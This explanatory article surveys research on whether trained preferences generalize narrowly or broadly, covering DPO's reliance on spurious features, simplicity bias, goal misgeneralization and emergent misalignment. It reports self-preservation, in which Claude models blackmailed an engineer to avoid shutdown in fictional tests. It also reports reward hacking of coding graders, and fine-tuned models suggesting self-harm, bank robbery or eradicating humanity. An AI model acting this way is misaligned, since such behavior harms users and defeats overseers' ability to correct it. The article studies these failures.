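# How Training Settings Affect Whether Learned Preferences Generalize Narrowly or Broadly

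## What it means for a preference to generalize narrowly or broadly

In machine learning, a learned preference is a trained network's steady tendency to produce one kind of output over another. For example, a chatbot may favor polite answers, or a game-playing agent may head for coins. When such a tendency appears across many situations, researchers often call it one of the model's values. Both terms describe behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when they can view its behavior as doing some task well. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it.

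Trainers can reward a preference in only a limited set of cases. The network's generalization is how it behaves in all other cases, and it depends partly on seemingly minor engineering choices, such as how varied the examples were or how far each update moved the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior).

### How training reinforces a preference

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives it broad knowledge but not the habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments of unrelated web text.

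Later stages add preferences in three main ways. With demonstrations, the model trains on example answers, and each update makes the tokens of those answers more likely. With preference pairs, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. With reward, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring system grades them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines pairs and reward by training a separate reward model on the pairs, which then grades the model's outputs.

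Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze it for a simplified model that scores an answer by adding up weighted features. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is then

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\tilde{\theta}^{\top}\Delta\phi\right)$$

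Here $\Delta\phi$ lists how much the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one on each feature, and $\tilde{\theta}$ holds the change in each feature's weight relative to a reference model, usually the model before this stage. $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference. The formula doesn't distinguish the features the trainers cared about from the others. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, putting weight on length lowers the loss too. In practice, longer responses are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, and RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew, according to earlier findings cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

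Several rules usually fit the same finite dataset. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such data can't distinguish these predictors, even though they may behave very differently after deployment. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of the weights can both do well in training but differ at test time, and that which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it reaches most readily) and on chance, such as the random initial weights.

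In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Training had never rewarded color over shape, so choosing by color is a mistake only if the trainers intended the agent to seek lines.

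More data of the same kind may not stop a model from relying on features that merely accompany quality. For their simplified model, and assuming the weights change little, Moya and colleagues prove that DPO will generally leave some weight on such features even with unlimited comparisons. In their summary, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, they also report that a neural network's accuracy on pairs where the training correlation was reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

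### Which feature, and how far

Calling a preference "narrow" or "broad" conflates two questions. One is whether the preference tracks the intended concept (the property the trainers had in mind) or an incidental feature that accompanied it in training. The other is the preference's reach, or how far beyond the training situations it affects behavior.

How broadly a preference generalizes is a matter of degree. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. A new fork of a familiar design is barely outside the training data. If the training forks had three to five tines, a six-tined fork is outside the data in one respect that matters, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is outside it in nearly every respect.

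A preference can track the intended concept and still apply only in a narrow range of situations. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools, which had been enough for chat. But in fictional test scenarios where the model acted as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in what the safety training covered. Training directly on scenarios that resembled the tests was a poor remedy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed in the tests, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

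The same researchers also produced a case of broad generalization. They trained a model on 3 million tokens of chat in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Advice to a worried user has no obvious surface cue in common with an agent's decision about its own shutdown, so the result is decent evidence, though not proof, that the preference tracked something close to the intended concept.

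Preferences for incidental features also vary in how broadly they generalize. In reward hacking, a model collects reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. It has learned to prefer passing the check, which in training went along with solving the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models that learned to hack coding tasks hacked other kinds of task only to a limited extent, and showed essentially no other misalignment. The paper describes a toolkit of context-dependent tricks with a slight drive to use them. A preference for an incidental feature also generalized modestly in the video game CoinRun, where agents ran to the right-hand end of each level because the coin had always been there in training.

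ChatGPT's preference for mentioning goblins generalized more broadly. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that unintentionally favored metaphors about creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a third of the mentions came in conversations where nobody had asked for that style. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's own outputs as later training data contributed to the habit.

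Even if the trainers had wanted goblins from the Nerdy personality, they would not have wanted them in answers outside that personality. Broad generalization is desirable for honesty but not for a house style, a role or a habit suited to one kind of task. It can also bring in associations that nobody chose. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on 99 statements of support for teams from the American South and another on 98 for teams from coastal states. Both copies then gave different political answers from the original. Asked to rate support for the immigration agency ICE from 0 to 9, the original model answered 5 and the fine-tuned copies often answered 0. The two copies resembled each other, with no clear lean to left or right, and Terry says they may simply have learned to voice opinions,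 or have lost some coherence. More alarmingly, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code can cause harmful behavior unrelated to coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### A worked example

Suppose trainers want an assistant to prefer accurate answers. They collect 1,000 comparisons, and the labelers always pick the accurate answer. The accurate answer is also the longer one in 980 of the comparisons and the shorter one in the other 20. Those 20 are the separating examples, the only cases in which choosing the accurate answer and choosing the longer answer give different results.

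A rule that always picks the longer answer scores 98% on this training set. On a new test where the longer answer is accurate only half the time, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

| Rule | Training | Test, features agree half the time | Test cases where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the accurate answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick the longer answer | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Pick the longer answer, with the 20 exceptions memorized | 100% | 50% | 0% |

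The 20 exceptions carry little weight in the DPO loss. A model with no preference has an average loss of 0.693. Putting the best possible weight on length and none on accuracy lowers the loss to 0.098, about 86% of the way to zero.

Early in training, a small difference in how strongly the network represents each feature can also decide which one it follows. Suppose each feature scores +1 when the preferred answer has more of it and −1 when it has less. Accuracy then averages 1 over the dataset, and length averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the first update moves each weight in proportion to that average, so the weight on length moves 96% as far as the weight on accuracy. But if the network represents length 3% more strongly than accuracy, it will choose the longer, inaccurate answer in all 20 exceptions after that update.

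A model with only two weights would come to rely on accuracy as training went on, because only accuracy accounts for all 1,000 labels. A large network can instead keep the length rule and memorize the exceptions, as in the table's last row. Its training score is then perfect, so we can't tell from the score that it still relies on length.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained image classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3%, but was only 60.0% on the kind of image it handled worst.

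### Measuring the feature and the reach

That 60.0% is a worst-group accuracy. Researchers sort the test cases into groups, one for each combination of label and incidental feature (waterbird on water, waterbird on land, and so on), and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy can be high even when the model fails on a small group. The length rule in the worked example has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

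Researchers can also find out which feature a preference tracks by changing the correlation between training and test and measuring accuracy. Moya and colleagues had a small Llama model choose hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, while details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with the right choice in training. The model scored 92% with the correlation intact, 74% with it removed and 64% with it reversed. The model was therefore using both kinds of information, since its score would have stayed about the same across the three tests if it had ignored details like the street number, and would have fallen close to zero on the reversed test if it had used only those details.

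Researchers usually measure how broadly a preference generalizes with a pair of rates. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models on, for example, unsafe medical advice. They then sample answers to new medical questions and to questions on topics absent from the training data, such as home repair, and a second language model judges each answer. The in-domain misalignment rate is the share of unsafe answers to medical questions, and the out-of-domain rate is the share on the other topics. Both rates are necessary because a low out-of-domain rate may mean either that the behavior stayed in its domain or that the model hardly learned it.

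*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this comparison to one number for behaviors trained under a fixed system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Narrowness is the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding any that ask for the behavior. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 30% under the others has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. A narrowness of zero can mean that the model always mentions goblins or that it never does.

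### The settings that trainers choose

At each training step, the network processes a group of examples, and the batch size is the number of examples in the group. The software uses these examples to compute the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate scales the size of the move. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into moves. Plain stochastic gradient descent uses only the current gradient, while Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each weight's move according to past gradients. An epoch is a full pass through the data. Terry's sports-team models trained for four epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002.

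Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps counteracting the shrinkage. A KL penalty acts on the model's outputs instead of its weights. It is named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it raises the loss as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In the DPO formula, $\beta$ sets the strength of this kind of penalty.

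LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it learns two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. At rank 32, which Terry used, these two matrices contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix, and their product can change the weights in at most 32 independent directions.

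## Simplicity bias and the choice between features that fit equally well

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on features or rules that are easier for the network to learn or represent. It helps decide which rule a network follows when several fit the training data equally well. The bias often helps networks generalize. A large network could memorize every label, but it usually finds a pattern that also holds for new cases, and simplicity bias is a leading explanation of why. The bias does harm when the simplest rule that fits tracks an incidental feature.

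Researchers broadly agree on this, but not on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists seven definitions and reports no consensus. Most of them call a feature simple if it has a short description, is learned early or is easy to extract from the input.

### What "simple" can mean

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs. Nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the compressed size of the list of outputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this for small networks with seven-bit inputs. There are 128 such inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ ways to label them all 0 or 1. The researchers drew the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded the labeling each network produced. The results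 fit a bound from earlier work, in which the probability of a labeling $f$ falls exponentially with its complexity $\tilde{K}(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants. They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2^{64}$ labelings fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of those at random does no better than guessing on the test half. The trained networks did much better when the true labeling was simple. In networks with tanh activation functions, a wider spread of initial weights weakened the bias toward simplicity, and errors on simple targets rose. So at least some of the bias is present before the first update.

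Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of data to this account. They model training as a search for the rule $p$ with the smallest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. A complex rule that predicts better overtakes a simple one when

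$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, the longer answer was the accurate one 98% of the time. Encoding the labels with the length rule takes about 0.14 more bits per comparison than with the accuracy rule. If the accuracy rule itself takes 500 more bits to describe, the length rule gives the shorter total description at 1,000 comparisons, and the accuracy rule does so above roughly 3,500.

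Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with color as a simple but unreliable clue. Their predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones, although real networks shifted gradually between features. More data didn't always lead networks to use the digit's shape. When they added watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did but took many bits to memorize, networks relied on shape at moderate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones. Adding data also didn't help in the preference training of Moya and colleagues, so a useful switch may require far more data or may never happen.

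Other researchers define simple features as the ones a network learns first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyzes an approximation in which a network's learning splits into components with different speeds. Shortcut features belong to the fast components, and they still contribute more to the output than other features after training has converged. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links this faster learning to variation in the raw input. In a set of red and green digits where color matched the label 90% of the time, differences between the two colors made up 25% of the variation in the images.

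How easily a network can extract information from an input doesn't depend only on how much information is there. An encrypted photograph holds the same information as the original but would be far harder for a network to use. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) scored 10,000 features of an image classifier by how early in its layers a linear readout could recover them. Sky, grass, lines and watermarks scored as simple, while ears, whiskers and insect legs scored as complex.

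These definitions agree only loosely. In Fel and colleagues' classifier, features that were harder to extract also tended to appear later in training, but the correlation was only about 0.5. The features that mattered most to its decisions weren't especially simple after the first pass through the data, but they were by the ninetieth. By this measure the bias developed during training, whereas Mingard and colleagues found a simplicity bias in untrained networks.

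### Predictive features and available features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) appeared when it was still common to treat simplicity bias as purely beneficial. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (not the Shah who wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*) called the existing notion of simplicity "vague". They instead measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. In their artificial data, every coordinate predicted the label perfectly. One coordinate needed a single cut to separate the classes, while the others needed four because the classes alternated in five bands.

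The networks used only the one-cut coordinate. Scrambling all the others, even when there were 249 of them, left the outputs essentially unchanged. The researchers then added noise so that the simple coordinate predicted only 95% of labels, while the seven-band coordinates predicted all of them. The networks still used the noisy coordinate and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. They reached 100% when the noisy coordinate was removed, so they could learn the better rule.

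The same pattern appeared in pictures that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle each indicated the class, but four standard image networks used only the digit.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two properties at work in these results. A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in training. Its availability is how easily the network can extract and use it. They built inputs from a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$:

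$$x = \alpha_c w_c z_c + \alpha_s w_s z_s$$

The $w$ terms are random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut's signal larger in the input without making it more predictive. The core feature's accuracy was fixed at 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks favored whichever feature was more available. When the shortcut was less predictive, they still favored it if its signal was strong enough, and deeper networks did so more. The baseline was the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some reliance on a correlated feature is sensible.

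Linear networks showed almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. They derived that the network's output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ measures how far apart the two classes lie on it, which determines how predictive the feature is. By this formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative.

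Another version of the experiment used pictures in which a circle's color and a square's color each predicted the label. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's color, even when it was the worse predictor. This may partly explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

Later work mostly qualifies the 2020 results rather than overturning them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digit-and-vehicle pictures and found that networks do respond to the vehicle when the analysis keeps only their top-ranked components. The networks had therefore learned something about the vehicle, even though they ignored it when classifying. The bias also persists when networks learn both features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,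 and more* (2024) reports on new classifiers trained on the internal representations of networks that had learned an easy and a hard feature. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied strongly on the easy one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks also favored simpler but less predictive features in textures, using a few coarse, low-frequency components although the many fine ones predicted better.

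Much of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers build datasets with obvious features because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### The yellow line and the gem

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at a random spot in each maze, so position didn't identify the goal, while color and shape identified it equally well. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. That figure comes from 102 test runs and excludes cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The result looks like a clear case of simplicity bias, which seems to predict that the agent would follow color, because color is already in the pixel values while the network has to compute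 shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to check that explanation. They first noticed that the software in the original test shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, which erased the red line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many runs, the gem may have been the only object the agent could detect.

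In a smaller maze, where objects stayed visible and came in pure colors, most of the first 100 agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose it.

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so the agent can find a yellow line by looking for high values in the red channel, the green channel or both. If it uses the red channel, a yellow gem stands out but a green line doesn't, while a red line doesn't stand out if it uses the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for color over shape comes mostly from this arbitrary choice of channel.

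To test this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line or a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. This is good support for the channel explanation, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so agents that use that grid and choose the line over the gem must be responding to something else, possibly shape. One agent favored a green line over a red line and a red line over a yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about both color and shape.

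Another result remains unexplained. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only the red channel carries any signal, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split about evenly between them. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the channel explanation alone doesn't predict a preference for either.

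The agents within each group differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes. Changing the seed could change which object a competent agent went for. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trains a single model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

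### What makes a feature simple for a particular network

The random seed doesn't always matter this much. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on images of simple objects whose color, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where these features disagreed. All three kinds relied on color far more than on any other feature, across 10 seeds. When they started training from weights that already encoded a shape, size or orientation rule and moved those weights far enough, the networks drifted toward color.

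The two studies are compatible if seeds matter mainly when the competing features are about equally available. The red and green channels of a yellow line are nearly interchangeable, but color and orientation are far from it. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, fitting the color labels took a network with about 1,200 weights, while 273,000 weights were not enough to fit the orientation labels. This explanation is inferred from two experiments with different kinds of training. A direct test would vary the gap in availability between the features and count how often changing the seed changes which feature the model learns.

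Which feature counts as simple also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on evidence that the usual bias comes largely from ReLU units. It uses an outer training loop to design new activation functions for each dataset. For ordinary image classification, the loop produced functions much like the standard ones. On data with several competing image features, different activation functions led the network to favor different features. Paren compared transformers, the architecture behind language models, with plain multilayer networks on features that depended on the combined parity (odd or even) of hidden sets of bits. The transformers did better with noisy features but worse with features that involved many bits. They also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so architecture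 may not explain all of the difference.

The input format also affects which features a model can easily use. The maze agent receives yellow as two signals, though people think of it as one color, and a different color encoding would have given the agent different shortcuts. Prior training also affects which features are easy to use. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), a base model tended to judge sentence pairs by shallow cues such as shared words, while its instruction-tuned version tended to use meaning.

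For language models, the most relevant measure is therefore how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work by Lovering and colleagues showing that this measure, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicts how much a feature influences a model's decisions. It finds a similar bias when fine-tuning uses rewards, so it is reasonable to expect the same of preferences. But none of these experiments measured how easily a model can extract honesty compared with, for example, telling users what they want to hear. Intuition about which is "simpler" is weak evidence. The intuitive explanation of the maze agent's behavior was wrong, and few people would have guessed that watermarks are among the easiest things for an image classifier to detect.

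### The objection that simplicity bias is circular

If "simple" means "whatever networks tend to learn", the claim that networks tend to learn simple features is true by definition and predicts nothing. Some of the literature is open to this objection. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on bird photographs, found that they relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and concluded that the background was more available than the bird. Because this conclusion was inferred from the classifiers' reliance on the background, it can't also explain that reliance.

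They answered this objection in their next experiment by changing the images. When they removed the background's color, deleted patches of it or enlarged the bird, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds went up. They had used the concept of availability to choose these changes, and accuracy might not have risen.

A second reply is to measure simplicity separately and then see whether it predicts which feature a network uses. Scimeca and colleagues found that a network needed about 1,200 weights to fit color alone, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. One of their architectures, trained on all four features together, relied on them in that order. Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity from datasets in which they had shuffled all the other features. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) suggests checking what a linear readout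 can recover from an untrained network, which takes even less computation.

A critic can answer that most of these measurements still depend on a neural network. Marty and colleagues, in effect, measure how many examples a network needs to learn a feature alone, and they find that the features it learns quickly alone tend to be the ones it relies on when several are present together. This finding isn't circular, because it could have turned out false, but it is a regularity about networks and doesn't explain why they learn color from few examples. Mingard and colleagues come closer to an independent standard because a compression program doesn't depend on a neural network, though their cleanest evidence comes from seven-bit inputs.

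Measuring in advance also works only for features somebody has thought to measure. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the equally predictive features. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But the three together couldn't account for the networks' perfect scores on images where all the features agreed, and the researchers suspect that the networks had learned a fourth, unlabeled feature.

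## Why narrow fine-tuning can change a language model broadly

Most of the classifiers and maze agents described so far started from random weights and had to learn every feature they used. A chat model already has many features when fine-tuning starts. To predict web text, it had to learn how doctors, con artists and fictional villains write, so it represents general traits such as caution, sarcasm and malice.

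These traits give fine-tuning a second way to fit a narrow dataset. Suppose every training answer contains bad medical advice. Fine-tuning can teach the model to give bad advice only on medical questions, or it can strengthen a general trait that makes bad advice more likely on any topic. Both changes would fit the data, because every training question is medical.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Models could learn the narrow solution, but the general one was more efficient and more stable. According to an earlier post on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, "efficient" means it reached a lower training loss, even allowing for the size of the change, and "stable" means its performance suffered less when it was disturbed. The researchers needed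 a KL penalty to produce the narrow solution, and further training without the penalty returned the model to the general one.

*Flamingos (among other things) reduce emergent misalignment* quotes one of the researchers on a possible reason why the general solution has a lower loss than the narrow one. A narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical, and a missed detection raises the loss sharply. As an illustration, suppose the general solution gives every training answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrow solution that gives 0.85 in 99 cases out of 100, but one in a million when it fails to recognize the topic, has an average loss of 0.30. A follow-up experiment gave the idea some support, since more obvious hints about the topic reduced the spread of the bad behavior.

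### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. In many of the requests, the user said they couldn't or wouldn't check the code. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers contained instructions for users to electrocute themselves or calls to eradicate humanity.

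*Open problems in emergent misalignment* reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight pre-selected questions. A comment below the post gives about 5% for an open model, Qwen-Coder. The rate varied between models that differed only in random seed, and small changes to a question's wording could also have a large effect. The researchers found no emergent misalignment when they put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, though they hadn't tested this extensively. Soligo and colleagues mention that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the emergent misalignment result.

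Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with better controls. They wrote secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests, then correct and incorrect answers for eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The control models were fine-tuned on the same topics, so neither the topic nor fine-tuning itself is enough to cause broad misalignment.

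Some of the original team later reported that narrow training data can shift behavior broadly even when no single example is harmful, which they call weird generalization. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as a case of emergent misalignment from facts that are individually harmless but together imply a persona. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A filter that checks each training example separately for harmful content could miss data like this.

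Domingues and colleagues also tested how general the effect is, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination, and left out test questions on the training topic. Their score for behavior $b$ is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b$ is the rate of the behavior in the original model $M$ or the fine-tuned model $M'$. A rise from 10% to 40% scores 0.33, because the behavior has covered a third of the remaining distance to 100%. Average scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Matched controls with harmless answers scored near zero.

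Ministral, at one extreme, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. In Qwen3.8-27B, at the other extreme, the LoRA adapters didn't modify the components that combine information across tokens in 48 of the 64 layers, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change.

Measured misalignment also depends on the choice of questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new score. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. "Emergent misalignment" therefore covers several patterns of behavior, and an explanation of one may not apply to the others.

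Some of the variation between models may come from how thoroughly each one learned the training behavior. Across the five models that Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned, the in-domain rate $p_{\text{ID}}$ and the out-of-domain rate $p_{\text{OOD}}$ roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each pair of domains. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, this line accounted for 97% of the variation. It was less reliable for models left out of the fit, where the median was 67% for unsafe advice. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as inside it, which is what one would expect if training had changed a general trait.

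### A shift of persona

Domingues and colleagues say the explanations for this spread are contested. Each is based on a different combination of models and data, so nobody has tested them all against one another.

The best-known explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a malicious or careless assistant would be more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens those traits, which then show up in other answers. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

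Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token) as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They found the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and recorded how its answers changed.

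The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the model's score for misalignment was still zero. Several of the other features with strong effects involve sarcasm.

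Two further results suggest that the trait exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so the model is unlikely to have learned a villain's behavior from the score alone. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in some of these models' written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in open models before any misaligned fine-tuning. In Gemma 3 27B, activating one such feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

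Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. If different bad datasets all brought out one "evil" character, they should push a model in the same internal direction. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

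Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer. For the instructed models, the average was −0.08, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil persona. However, the instructed models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as with fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

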